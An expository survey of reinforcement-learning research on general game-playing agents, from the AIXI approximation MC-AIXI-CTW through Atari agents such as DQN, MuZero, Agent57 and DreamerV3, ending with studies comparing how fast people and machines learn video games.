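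Kuhn poker uses three cards, and each player can bet one extra chip. The agent played second against an opponent with an equilibrium strategy, which no player can exploit. The most the second player can win on average is 1/18 of a chip per round, which rounds to the agent's 0.06. Over 5,000 rounds, luck alone moves such an average by about 0.02, so the score is consistent with perfect play but does not prove it. The score also does not show that the agent learned to bluff, because bluffing with the lowest card against this opponent earns the same on average as not bluffing. The agent had only two actions and six possible observations but still needed five million rounds, probably because the luck of the deal hides small differences between good and bad play.

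Rock-paper-scissors shows the value of looking ahead. In one version of the game, the opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. Farias, Moallemi and colleagues introduced this opponent in *Universal Reinforcement Learning* (2007) and worked out that the best strategy is to keep playing scissors until rock beats it, then play paper once. On average, this cycle takes four rounds and gains one point, or 0.25 per round. The agent matched this score, so it had learned to invite a loss to win the next round.

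The choice of planner mattered most in Extended Tiger, a game with a tiger behind one door and gold behind the other. Opening the right door earns 30 points and opening the wrong one loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time, but it only works while the agent is sitting, and the agent has to stand up before it can open a door. If two listens agree, they are right 97% of the time, and opening the other door is then worth about 26 points on average. Opening a door at random is worth −35. The shallow planner assumes random moves after the first one, so it gives standing up a very low value. It scored −0.97, about what an agent would get by listening forever, while the full planner scored 3.97.

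In the table's other six domains, the two planners scored within 0.03 of each other. Veness and colleagues suggest that performance in their modest test domains depended more on an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead.

### Pac-Man

The ninth domain was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states. The agent received 16 bits of information rather than the full screen: four for walls next to it, four for ghosts in view, four for food in view, three for the smell of food at different distances, and one for whether a power pill was active. It lost 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught. It gained 10 points for each food pellet and 100 for clearing the maze.

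After watching the agent play, Veness and colleagues judged that it had learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, perhaps because the published list of rewards includes no points for catching them. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight, possibly because its memory was too short. One cycle of Pac-Man takes 26 bits, so its 96-bit context covered fewer than four moves and, in an empty corridor, held nothing useful.

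The agent's score rose with more practice and with more simulated futures per move. Nobody knows the best possible score in this version of the game, so it is hard to say how well the agent played.

### How far it was one agent

The same learning and planning code ran in all nine domains and started from scratch in each. But Veness and colleagues chose several settings separately for each domain. The context ranged from 32 to 96 bits, and the horizon from two moves in Kuhn poker to twelve in the grid. This may be a minor problem, because larger values make the agent more capable and increase running time only proportionally. One set of large values might have worked in every domain, although the researchers did not report such a run.

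Setting the exploration schedule takes more outside help, because an experimenter has to know roughly how long each game takes to learn. The chance of a random move halved about every 69 cycles in the corridor and about every 690,000 cycles in noughts and crosses.

Hutter wrote that the agent had no domain knowledge, and it's true that the agent wasn't given the rules of the games. But the designers decided what it could observe, and in Pac-Man the 16 bits of each observation already separated walls, ghosts and food. The agent had to learn which bits lead to reward, but not how to recognise a ghost in a picture. Several of the tasks were also standard problems from the research literature, so the designers already knew them.

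The nine domains give encouraging but limited evidence that the agent's success continued as tasks grew harder. The number of possible observations ranges from one in the corridor to 65,536 in Pac-Man, where the agent still improved with practice. But no other domain is that large.

### Whether it was the first

Hutter also wrote that "for the first time" the same agent could adapt to diverse environments without domain knowledge. Comparisons by Veness and colleagues cast some doubt on this.

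One of the two baselines Veness and colleagues used was U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum described in a 1996 doctoral thesis. It also sorts histories with a tree, but it commits to a single tree and splits a branch only when a statistical test finds that the histories in it lead to different rewards. Its serious weaknesses included slow tests, which limited it to 50,000 cycles in two days of training, and no guarantee of finding a good tree. Because no public version existed, the researchers wrote their own and tuned it for each domain. MC-AIXI-CTW equalled or beat U-Tree in every domain where they compared the two, but U-Tree still learned to play most of these small games well without being told the rules.

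The other baseline, Active-LZ, was designed by Farias and colleagues and builds its tree as Lempel–Ziv compression does. They proved that its average performance approaches the best possible whenever only a limited number of recent steps matters, but it learned slowly in practice. Veness and colleagues report in their shorter paper that MC-AIXI-CTW was optimal within a million rounds of biased rock-paper-scissors, while Active-LZ was still below the optimum after 100 million. Active-LZ could not finish noughts and crosses in a reasonable time, because it goes through every possible observation on each move.

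Earlier work had also approximated AIXI itself. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, tested one such approximation on five games in which two players repeatedly choose between two actions. The games were small enough for the agent to search eight rounds ahead by brute force. The agent considered only opponents whose next move depends on the previous round, rather than all programs, and Poland and Hutter say such a class is "not truly universal".

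In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who betrays the other always gains in the current round, but both do better if they keep cooperating. The agent soon learned to cooperate with "tit for tat", an opponent that copies the agent's last move, and with an opponent that cooperates only after two cooperative moves in a row. It never learned to cooperate with an opponent that requires three. To see that giving up reward for three rounds might bring more later, it would have had to search much further ahead, and the search grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In another game, Stag Hunt, it failed against the two-move opponent when it searched eight rounds ahead but succeeded when it searched nine. A rival algorithm that explored more learned to cooperate in all these cases, but it needed thousands of rounds where the AIXI-like agent often needed fewer than a hundred.

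Hutter later wrote that these results confirmed AIXI's theoretical optimality as far as limited experiments can. The failure against the three-move opponent doesn't contradict any theorem. Orseau proved that AIXI can stop exploring too early, and this failure is a practical case of that problem. Hutter also mentions Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks, and Sergey Pankov's 2008 proposal to sample programs at random according to their universal prior.

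Veness and colleagues claim to have built the first feasible general agent that approximates AIXI directly and in a way that scales. This claim is narrower than Hutter's and easier to defend.

### How much of AIXI was left

AIXI is called *universal* because it considers all computable hypotheses, which MC-AIXI-CTW does not do. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* describes context tree weighting as an efficient approximation of Solomonoff's method, but this overstates the similarity. Suppose a game has a key and, a hundred moves later, a door that opens only if the agent took the key. A short program can describe this game, so AIXI would soon give that hypothesis substantial weight. MC-AIXI-CTW cannot represent the rule unless the agent's recent observations show that it has the key.

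Veness and colleagues say their agent will do badly if no suffix tree of limited depth predicts the environment well, and will need an impractical amount of experience if only a large tree can predict it well. They considered it unrealistic to expect the program to cope with real-world images or sound. Even a black-and-white picture of 32 by 32 dots has 1,024 bits, more than ten times the longest context they used.

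The second limit they name is exploration. Planning for what the agent might learn, as AIXI does, takes too much computation unless the horizon is unrealistically short, so the program relied on random moves to explore.

AIXI's preference for simple models and its way of planning remained. The experiments tested the planner directly, and it made a large difference in one domain and a small one in a few others. Simulating more possible futures also helped, especially in the two Tiger problems. These results give some support to treating AIXI as a standard to aim at, since a closer approximation of its planning did better. The experiments included no similar test of the preference for simplicity, such as giving all trees equal starting weights.

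The program's predictions are guaranteed to converge on the truth if the environment's rules never change and only a limited number of recent cycles matter. If every mistake is also reversible, its average reward should approach the best possible, although Veness and colleagues admit that this part of their argument is not completely rigorous. These guarantees are useful but close to the one Active-LZ already had.

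### Later approximations

In 2010 Veness and colleagues suggested replacing the most recent bits with the answers to yes-or-no questions about the whole history. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng did this in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022). Designers write a large set of questions in a formal logic, and the agent looks for the useful ones. It draws many random subsets of the questions and checks, for each possible reward, which questions help identify situations where that reward is likely. The agent keeps the questions that pass this check often enough and runs context tree weighting on their answers. Because a question can refer to something that happened long ago, this agent could handle the key and the door if somebody had written a question about keys.

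They tested the agent on controlling epidemics that spread through large networks of contacts, which is much closer to a real-world problem than noughts and crosses. They call it the richest direct approximation of AIXI so far. But it is richer partly because people can now supply background knowledge, so its successes are weaker evidence about learning from scratch. They write that after twenty years it "remains an open problem" whether anyone can build a good practical approximation of AIXI.

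Work since then has been mostly theoretical. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) still describes practical approximations as a key area of interest, citing the program of Veness and colleagues as its example. *A Model-Free Universal AI* may lead to a different kind of program. Its agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each action instead of simulating possible futures. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random moves. Most practical reinforcement learning already works without a model of the environment, but all earlier optimal agents in this theory had one. The paper's main result is a proof that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance, provided that its hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards. The paper also includes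 experiments with a version that a computer can run.

By 2026, the direct line of research had produced richer models and better theorems, but no program that settled the question Yang-Zhao and colleagues called open.

### Whether this answered the critics

Hutter thought the program was "finally muting" the complaint that his theory was only a theory. Veness and colleagues say, more modestly, that their work shows AIXI can inspire practical algorithms, which had been unclear. Their experiments support this and show that something useful can come of an uncomputable ideal.

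The program's computing time per move grows only in proportion to its context and horizon, a great improvement on AIXItl, where every extra bit doubles the time. But much of the difficulty now lies in getting enough experience. If the next bit depends irregularly on 20 earlier ones, the tree needs about a million branches, and the agent must visit each one before it can predict well there.

Wang objected that intelligence means coping with limited resources and with tasks the designers had not foreseen. MC-AIXI-CTW works with limited resources, since it can stop planning at any moment and still offer a move, and it does not slow down as its history grows. It did not have to cope with unforeseen tasks. Its use of one learning rule in nine domains is a small counterexample to the view that intelligence is too varied for a formula. The domains are less varied than they look, though, because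 in all of them the agent succeeds by learning which recent events predict reward. The experiments did not address embedded agency.

Most of these results are about as likely whether or not AGI is near, so they are weak evidence that it is. Standard methods can easily solve the eight smaller domains when given the rules, and U-Tree learned most of them without the rules. Pac-Man is better evidence, because it was far larger and the agent kept improving. To learn the hundreds of arcade games that Hutter had in mind, the program would have needed either a person to prepare suitable bits for each game or a predictor that could handle the screen. The programs that later learned arcade games from the screen used neural networks instead of context trees.

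## Experiments with dozens of arcade games

In July 2012, five months after Hutter named arcade games as the next goal, *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software for testing a single algorithm on hundreds of them. Its co-authors included Joel Veness, the first author of the MC-AIXI-CTW paper, who was by then at the University of Alberta.

The software imitates the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977 with more than 500 games. An agent receives the screen image, which is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. Its reward is the change in the score. Each image takes 235,200 bits, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW's version of Pac-Man supplied 16 bits that its designers had chosen. The games also make fairer tests than most because companies wrote them to entertain people, so researchers could not tailor them to an algorithm.

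### Five games for tuning, fifty for testing

A researcher can adjust a program until it does well on certain games and learn little about how it would do on others. Bellemare and colleagues therefore tuned their programs on only five games. They then drew 50 more at random from 123 suitable ones, and recommended testing a program on these only once, with no changes afterwards. One of their own methods, which looked for objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games but far worse on the rest.

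The learning programs used standard methods of the time. On 40 of 55 games, they beat simple strategies such as repeating one joystick action. Programs that planned ahead by running the emulator did much better. In Asterix, the best planner scored 290,700 points, while the best learner scored 987. The comparison isn't fair, because the planner had a perfect model of the game and took about 15 seconds over each action, but it suggests that the main difficulty was learning how a game works from its pictures. Planning helped less in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things right before scoring any points.

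### The deep Q-network

DeepMind published the deep Q-network, or DQN, in *Nature*, in February 2015. "Q" is the traditional symbol for the value of an action. The program learns from the picture and the score by repeating five steps:

1. Shrink the last four screens to 84 by 84 grey dots and feed them to a neural network. One screen shows where a ball is, and four show where it is going.
2. Have the network output one number for each action. The number estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now and plays well afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less.
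3. Take the action with the highest number, or sometimes a random one. The share of random actions falls from 100% to 10% during training.
4. Store the screens, the action, the reward and the screens that followed in a memory of the latest million steps.
5. Draw 32 stored steps at random and use them to correct the network.

Each correction moves the network's estimate toward a slightly better-informed one. Suppose the network valued "left" at 5, but moving left earned 1 point and led to a screen where the best action has an estimated value of 6. If a reward one step later counts for 99% as much, the new estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, so the program adjusts the network to value "left" more highly in that situation. Over many corrections, the network also learns to value the earlier moves that lead to points.

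The random draws in step 5 matter because successive screens are almost identical, and a network that trains on them in order tends to forget everything else. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that DQN performed much worse without this replayed experience.

DeepMind used the same network design and settings for 49 games. The agent started afresh on each one and played 200 million frames, about 39 days at the console's normal speed. A professional games tester supplied the human baseline, and the researchers rescaled every score:

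human-normalised score = 100% × (agent's score − random score) ÷ (tester's score − random score)

DQN reached more than 75% of a professional human tester's score on 29 of the 49 games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at the side and let the ball bounce around behind the wall. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored nothing.

This was a much better result than MC-AIXI-CTW's, because nobody had told the agent which parts of the picture were walls or ghosts. The designers did give some help by choosing the settings through informal trials on five of the 49 games. They also counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1 so that the same settings would suit all the games, but this left the agent unable to tell a large reward from a small one.

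### MuZero and Agent57

DQN does not predict the next screen or look ahead. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) returned to planning with MuZero, a program with three connected parts. The first turns recent screens into a list of numbers called the *hidden state*. The second takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state, suggests promising actions and estimates the total reward to come.

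MuZero uses these parts to simulate 50 continuations before choosing an action in an Atari game, or 800 in a board game. The model can leave out scenery that does not affect the score, because its hidden state does not have to describe the picture. MC-AIXI-CTW, by contrast, had to predict every bit of what it observed.

At chess and the Japanese game shogi, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that was given the rules, and at Go it did slightly better. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of the tester's after 20 billion frames of play on each. A version that reused its old experience more reached 731% with 200 million frames per game, the same number DQN used.

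Despite these averages, agents failed completely at some games. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) points out that MuZero scored 27,469% in Beam Rider but played Venture no better than chance, and that it beat the tester on only 51 of the 57 games. Some of the remaining games were difficult because hundreds of actions may pass before the first reward. Others were difficult because the consequences of a mistake arrive very late. In Skiing, for example, missing a gate adds a five-second penalty, but the game reports it only at the end of the run.

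Agent57 simultaneously learns 32 ways of playing, which differ in how large a bonus the agent gives itself for reaching unfamiliar screens and in how much it values later rewards. A reward 1,000 steps away loses almost all its value if each step of delay reduces it by 1%, but keeps about 90% if each step reduces it by only 0.01%. The smaller reduction is necessary in Skiing, but using it in every game made learning unstable in a simpler agent. Agent57 therefore has a controller that tries the 32 ways of playing and favours whichever has recently scored best.

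Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human tester on all 57 games. It did so on 51 of them within 5 billion frames, but it needed 78 billion for Skiing. Its designers had studied the games on which earlier agents failed and built remedies for them, so the games used for tuning were no longer strictly separate from those used for testing.

### What the scores leave out

The Atari console has no random number generator, so the same joystick movements from the same start always produce the same game. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a sequence of movements, without responding to the screen. DeepMind varied the starting conditions when it tested DQN, which made memorising harder but still possible.

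Marlos Machado, Veness and others recommended a better remedy, *sticky actions*, in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). At each step, the emulator has a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. A memorised sequence soon goes wrong, so the agent has to react to what it sees.

The human baseline is also weak, because 100% represents a different level of skill in each game. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098, the tester scored −4,337, and the best possible score is −3,272. A perfect run therefore scores only 108%, so an agent must play almost perfectly to beat the tester. In Beam Rider, MuZero reached 27,469%, so the tester was far below the highest achievable score. Marin Toromanoff and colleagues argued in 2019 for comparing agents with human record scores instead. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accept that the usual baseline may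 underestimate human ability, and that all agents of the time were far from optimal in some games.

Researchers also have some freedom in what they report. Agent57's published score for each game is the highest average it reached at any point in training, which favours an agent whose performance goes up and down.

### DreamerV3 and the agents of 2026

More recently, researchers have tried to cover more kinds of task with less adjustment. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks using the same hyperparameters for all of them. The tasks include Atari games, simulated robots, three-dimensional mazes and the building game Minecraft.

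DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, which compresses each observation and predicts the next compressed observation, the reward, and whether the game will continue. The agent then trains inside this model. One network chooses actions for a short imagined sequence, another estimates the reward that will follow, and both improve without playing the real game. In the real game, DreamerV3 uses the first network's choice without any search.

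One obstacle to using the same settings everywhere is that some tasks pay rewards of 1 and others pay thousands. DreamerV3 handles this by compressing large numbers before predicting them:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

A reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 10,000 becomes 9.21. The larger reward is now only about 13 times the smaller one, so the same settings can work for both, and the agent can still tell them apart. DQN counted both as 1, so it could not distinguish them.

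*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that DreamerV3 outscored MuZero on the 57 Atari games with sticky actions and 200 million frames, using far less computing power. DreamerV3 was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a designed series of lessons. To get a diamond, a player has to obtain 12 items in a world newly generated for each game. Every copy of DreamerV3 that the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, about 58 days of play. But they made blocks easier to break, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random rarely holds a key down for long enough to break one.

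DreamerV3's designers worked out its learning rule by hand. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) used a program to search for a rule instead. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary, gives the resulting rule's Atari score as 13.86 times the tester's, averaged over the middle half of the results. This beat every earlier hand-designed rule. But the search used the Atari games, so the score is better evidence about automatic tuning than about performance on unfamiliar tasks.

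The hardest games remain hard under stricter conditions. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, tested an agent called Wayfarer on ten of them. They used sticky actions, one set of settings and a single running copy of each game, whereas Agent57 collected experience from many copies at once. Wayfarer learns *options*, skills that last for many steps, by looking for parts of a game that are difficult to travel between. In the detective game Private Eye, finding a gun takes about 600 correct decisions in a row, but one of Wayfarer's options leads to it.

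Wayfarer's median score was 69% of the tester's, roughly the same as DreamerV3's and higher than those of two older agents. None of the four got a positive score in Pitfall!, a jungle game, although Wayfarer had learned to cross puddles and jump over holes. Agent57 had beaten the tester at all ten games, but with up to 390 times as much play.

The table shows how much each agent played each game to achieve the main results. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced the MEME agent, which reduced the 78 billion frames Agent57 needed by a factor of 200.

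| Agent | Frames per game | Time at normal speed | Result against the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 200 million | 39 days | Above 75% on 29 of 49 games |
| MuZero (2019) | 20 billion | 10.6 years | Above 100% on 51 of 57 games |
| Agent57 (2020) | 78 billion | 41 years | Above 100% on all 57 games |
| MEME (2022) | 390 million | 75 days | Above 100% on all 57 games |
| Wayfarer (2026) | 200 million | 39 days | Median of 69% on the ten hardest games |

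By 2020, researchers had come close to the result that Hutter said would be "sensational". One algorithm had learned 57 games by trial and error alone and played each better than a professional tester. That is still short of hundreds of games, but Bellemare and colleagues drew most of the 57 at random, so an algorithm that can learn all of them can probably learn most of the others too. This inference is less safe because later designers had spent years studying the same 57 games.

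The results are also much better evidence than MC-AIXI-CTW's that success continues as tasks grow harder. Agents went from 16 prepared bits of input to the whole screen, and then to Minecraft's three-dimensional worlds. An observer in 2012 could reasonably have doubted that this would happen, so it should have raised their estimate of what general learning methods can do.

### One algorithm or one player

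DQN, MuZero, Agent57 and DreamerV3 are methods that train a new network for each game, so the network that plays Pong has not been trained on Breakout, whereas a person who has learned fifty games can play all fifty. Hutter asked only for a single algorithm, so these agents meet his condition, but an AGI would need all its skills in one system.

DeepMind's Gato (2022) was an early attempt at this. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes how Gato used a single set of network weights for many kinds of task by turning all its data into one long sequence for a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Gato could play Atari games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm. But it learned by imitating experts rather than by trial and error, and Hafner and colleagues note that this approach only works where expert examples exist. For the Atari games, the experts were other programs,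 each trained on a single game.

Agents of this kind often play much worse than specialists. JAT, a later agent that also uses one network for many tasks, scored 2% of the tester's level in Beam Rider, 6% in Amidar and 17% in Alien, according to *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). It scored 772% in Boxing, but the baseline there is low, because the tester finished only about 12 points above random play in a game where 100 points is a knockout. A method that adjusts JAT's behaviour while it plays raised its Alien score to 26% but left Beam Rider at 2%.

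A single world model for several games may combine the two approaches. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) trained one on recorded play, with 100,000 samples from each game, and let an agent practise entirely inside it. In the real games, the agent eventually performed about as well as the recorded play. This shows that one model can learn how several games work, though the agent still depended on experience it had not gathered itself.

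Imitation has already let single networks play more games than Hutter had in mind. *NitroGen* (2026) trained one network on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, including modern 3D ones. The network learned which buttons people press in which situations, whereas Hutter described learning by trial and error.

General-purpose models that can read images are also candidates for a single agent that plays many games. *AtariBench* (2026) gave several of them 30 seconds of play at a time and compared them with agents that had each trained on one game. The specialists came first in 14 of the 16 games. They played without sticky actions, which may have helped them, and the general models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was no longer Google's newest. Even so, in late 2026 a specialist network from a public library was still usually better at Atari games.

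### What the arcade agents owed to the theory

Three people connect Hutter's theory to these results. Shane Legg developed the theory's measure of intelligence in his 2008 doctoral thesis and co-founded DeepMind two years later. Veness and David Silver, who had both worked on MC-AIXI-CTW, also went to DeepMind. All three helped frame the problem behind the deep Q-network. Veness also worked on its testing platform, and Silver on the algorithm. Silver later helped design MuZero and the program that searched for learning rules.

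They brought the theory's goal of a general-purpose agent with them. An average over 57 games is a rough version of Legg and Hutter's sum, with games weighted equally instead of by complexity. But the test was not derived from the formula. Bellemare and colleagues, including Veness, wrote that formal measures of this kind needed "much more work" before they could rival a large set of human-designed games. Other researchers had pursued the same goal without AIXI. In 1993, Barney Pell argued for programs that could play any game from a description of it, and his work strongly influenced a yearly competition in general game playing.

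Most of these agents' methods came from outside the theory of AIXI. DQN's rule for correcting its estimates, its replay of past experience and its type of network all date from the early 1990s or earlier, before AIXI. None of the agents in the table weighs all computable hypotheses or uses the universal prior. MuZero's search resembles MC-AIXI-CTW's because both were based partly on programs that play Go.

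MC-AIXI-CTW has at least one direct technical link to later arcade-game agents. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind rewarded an agent for exploring unfamiliar screens. They measured unfamiliarity with a relative of context tree weighting, the prediction method used in MC-AIXI-CTW, and their agent got much further in Montezuma's Revenge than DQN had. Agent57 also gives itself rewards for novelty, but measures it with neural networks.

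Computing power mattered at least as much as any of these ideas. MC-AIXI-CTW ran on one workstation. MuZero processed its 20 billion frames in 12 hours, about 7,700 times faster than a person could play them. An algorithm that needs this much practice, about ten years at human speed, is useful only with enough computing power to finish it within a day.

The arcade results give mixed support to Hutter's claim that AIXI is a standard practical agents should aim for. In Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero learned faster and ended with a much higher score than a version without planning. Across all the games, however, extra planning during play helped only slightly, with no further gain beyond about 100 imagined continuations. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested an agent that does not plan. Its median score was 2,358%, almost the same as the 2,382% they list for MuZero,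 and it beat the tester on three more games.

Of these agents, DreamerV3 resembles AIXI most closely in outline, since it learns to predict everything it observes and chooses actions by imagining their results. Its designers found that its performance depends mainly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and less on predicting rewards, which fits the theory's emphasis on prediction. But they trace the idea of a world model to Richard Sutton's work in 1991, nine years before Hutter proposed AIXI.

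Hutter thought a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW might master the arcade games, but none has. Theory has since followed practice in one respect, because the universal agent AIQI estimates the value of each action directly, as the deep Q-network did eleven years earlier.

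## Comparisons of how fast people and machines learn games

The arcade agents played each game for weeks or years, while the professional tester they were compared with had practised for about two hours. Several research groups have studied this gap by giving people and programs the same game and measuring how much experience each needs.

### Frostbite

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compares how fast people and machines learn Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding birds, crabs and bears, and must get inside before time runs out. After 924 hours of play, DQN scored less than 10% of a human tester's result. Later versions of the network reached 83% and 96%, but they learned slowly. One of them was below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random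 play, and at 46% after 231 hours.

Two of the researchers then tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. They scored 3,520 and 4,060 after about five minutes of practice, and 7,810 and 6,710 within twenty minutes. The tester had averaged 4,335. The trial was informal, and both players already knew a lot about the game.

In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited 127 people online, each of whom played one of four unfamiliar games for at least 15 minutes. The players knew only which keys to use, but they did better than chance within the first minute. In three of the four games they reached the tester's level within 15 minutes, and in all four they took only a few minutes to outscore an improved DQN that had played for 115 hours. The comparison with the tester slightly favors the players, because it uses each player's best score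 so far, while the tester's score is an average. The network overtook people in two of the games, Amidar and Stargunner, after about 920 hours.

In Frostbite, the 71 ordinary players averaged 356 points in their first game and took about five minutes to reach 1,000, so Lake's two colleagues were unusually quick. Another 72 players who had read the original instruction manual averaged 1,848, and 72 who had watched a competent player for 86 seconds averaged 1,144. The manual, which DQN has no way of using, explains the rules but gives no moves to copy, so its readers' higher scores suggest that people use it to form a model of the game and then plan with that model.

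People can also switch to a new goal immediately. Lake and colleagues list some alternative goals for Frostbite, such as getting the lowest possible score or touching every floe exactly once, and argue that the network would need a lot of retraining for each. They also expected small changes to the game to ruin the network's play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) supports this prediction. Agents that scored about 300 at Frostbite scored between 4 and 11 after the researchers moved the floes. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, agents that normally scored over 30 scored 7 or less when all the cars stood still.

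### Taking away what people know

These results may mean that machines lack an efficient method of learning, or that people know much of the game before they start. A reviewer raised the second possibility with Lake and colleagues, objecting that a person comes to Frostbite after years of experience with related problems, while DQN starts from nothing. The researchers agreed and replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch and a machine meant to learn like a person shouldn't either.

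Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps players. They built a game in which the player fetches a key and opens a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They then made versions that changed how things looked or worked but kept the layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

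| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (spikes look like ice cream) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As in the fourth row, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
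| Dummy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects are gone | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key is for helped players, but two more general ideas helped more: that a distinct object is worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. The researchers raised the payment for the hardest version from $1 to $2.25 because so many people gave up, so 20 minutes may underestimate how long people need to finish it.

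When Tsividis and colleagues blurred the animals in Frostbite for 63 players, the average first score was 417, not significantly different from the usual 356. This seems to conflict with Dubey's results, but the floes and the igloo were still recognisable, and recognising a bird doesn't help a player much in working out what it does in Frostbite. In Dubey's game, players can infer the goal from a recognisable key and door.

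Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning agent that seeks out surprising situations, using a smaller game that it could manage. The agent needed about 4 million actions, whether the game looked normal or had unfamiliar textures. People needed about 3,000 actions for the normal version and 6,500 for the other, so their advantage over the agent fell from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. The agent slowed markedly only when similar things no longer looked similar, in which case it needed about twice as many actions. Its type of neural network treats similar patterns alike wherever they appear on the screen, so even this agent had some built-in knowledge.

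If removing every visual cue also made people 11 times slower in the small game, the agent would still need about 120 times as many actions as they would. Visual knowledge therefore seems to explain a good part of the gap, but not all of it. The rest may not come from a better learning method, because the players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals.

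Such knowledge can also make people play worse. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess and missed rewards hidden elsewhere, because reaching her ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### EMPA, an agent with human-like concepts

If knowledge explains the gap, a machine with similar knowledge should learn about as fast as a person. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built one called EMPA. It starts with the assumptions that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that some of them move, chase or flee, and that events happen when two objects touch. It learns a game by repeating four steps:

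1. Consider possible rules, written in a small language for describing video games. A rule might be that the player wins when no blue objects remain.
2. Use Bayes' rule to score the possible sets of rules by how well they explain what has happened so far.
3. Find kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch, and make it a goal to bring them together.
4. Use the most probable rules to simulate possible futures, and search for a way to win or to reach such a goal. The search gives credit for completing subgoals and for getting closer to them.

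With ten kinds of object, the language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. Yet about 125 bits of information are enough to identify one of them, and a single collision can rule out a huge number.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people playing each. Every object was a plain coloured block, and the colours varied between players, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster. The measure of efficiency was

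(levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. One who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, about 1,600 times less. The first is roughly how people did in Bait, a game about pushing boxes into holes to reach a key, and the second is roughly how a DQN variant did.

EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency in 79 of the 90 games and did better than people in about two-thirds of them. The DQN variant was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22.

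So the right concepts can close a gap in learning speed of a thousandfold or more, at least in simple games. But EMPA also needed its planned exploration. When the researchers kept its concepts but replaced that exploration with random moves, it failed to win many of the games.

EMPA is much weaker evidence for general intelligence. All 90 games can be described in the language EMPA uses for its hypotheses, and the program receives a list of objects and positions instead of a picture. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in environments that fit its assumptions less well. In terms of Hutter's theory, EMPA's designers chose a language in which the right hypotheses are short. This choice is harmless only if they know in advance what kind of world the agent will face.

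### Learning in two hours

Other researchers gave agents little extra knowledge and tried to make them learn more from each minute of play. Their usual test is Atari 100k, which Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced in a 2020 paper. An agent may take 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the agent gets 111 minutes of play per game at normal speed, close to the tester's two hours of practice. The selection leaves out games that require advanced exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

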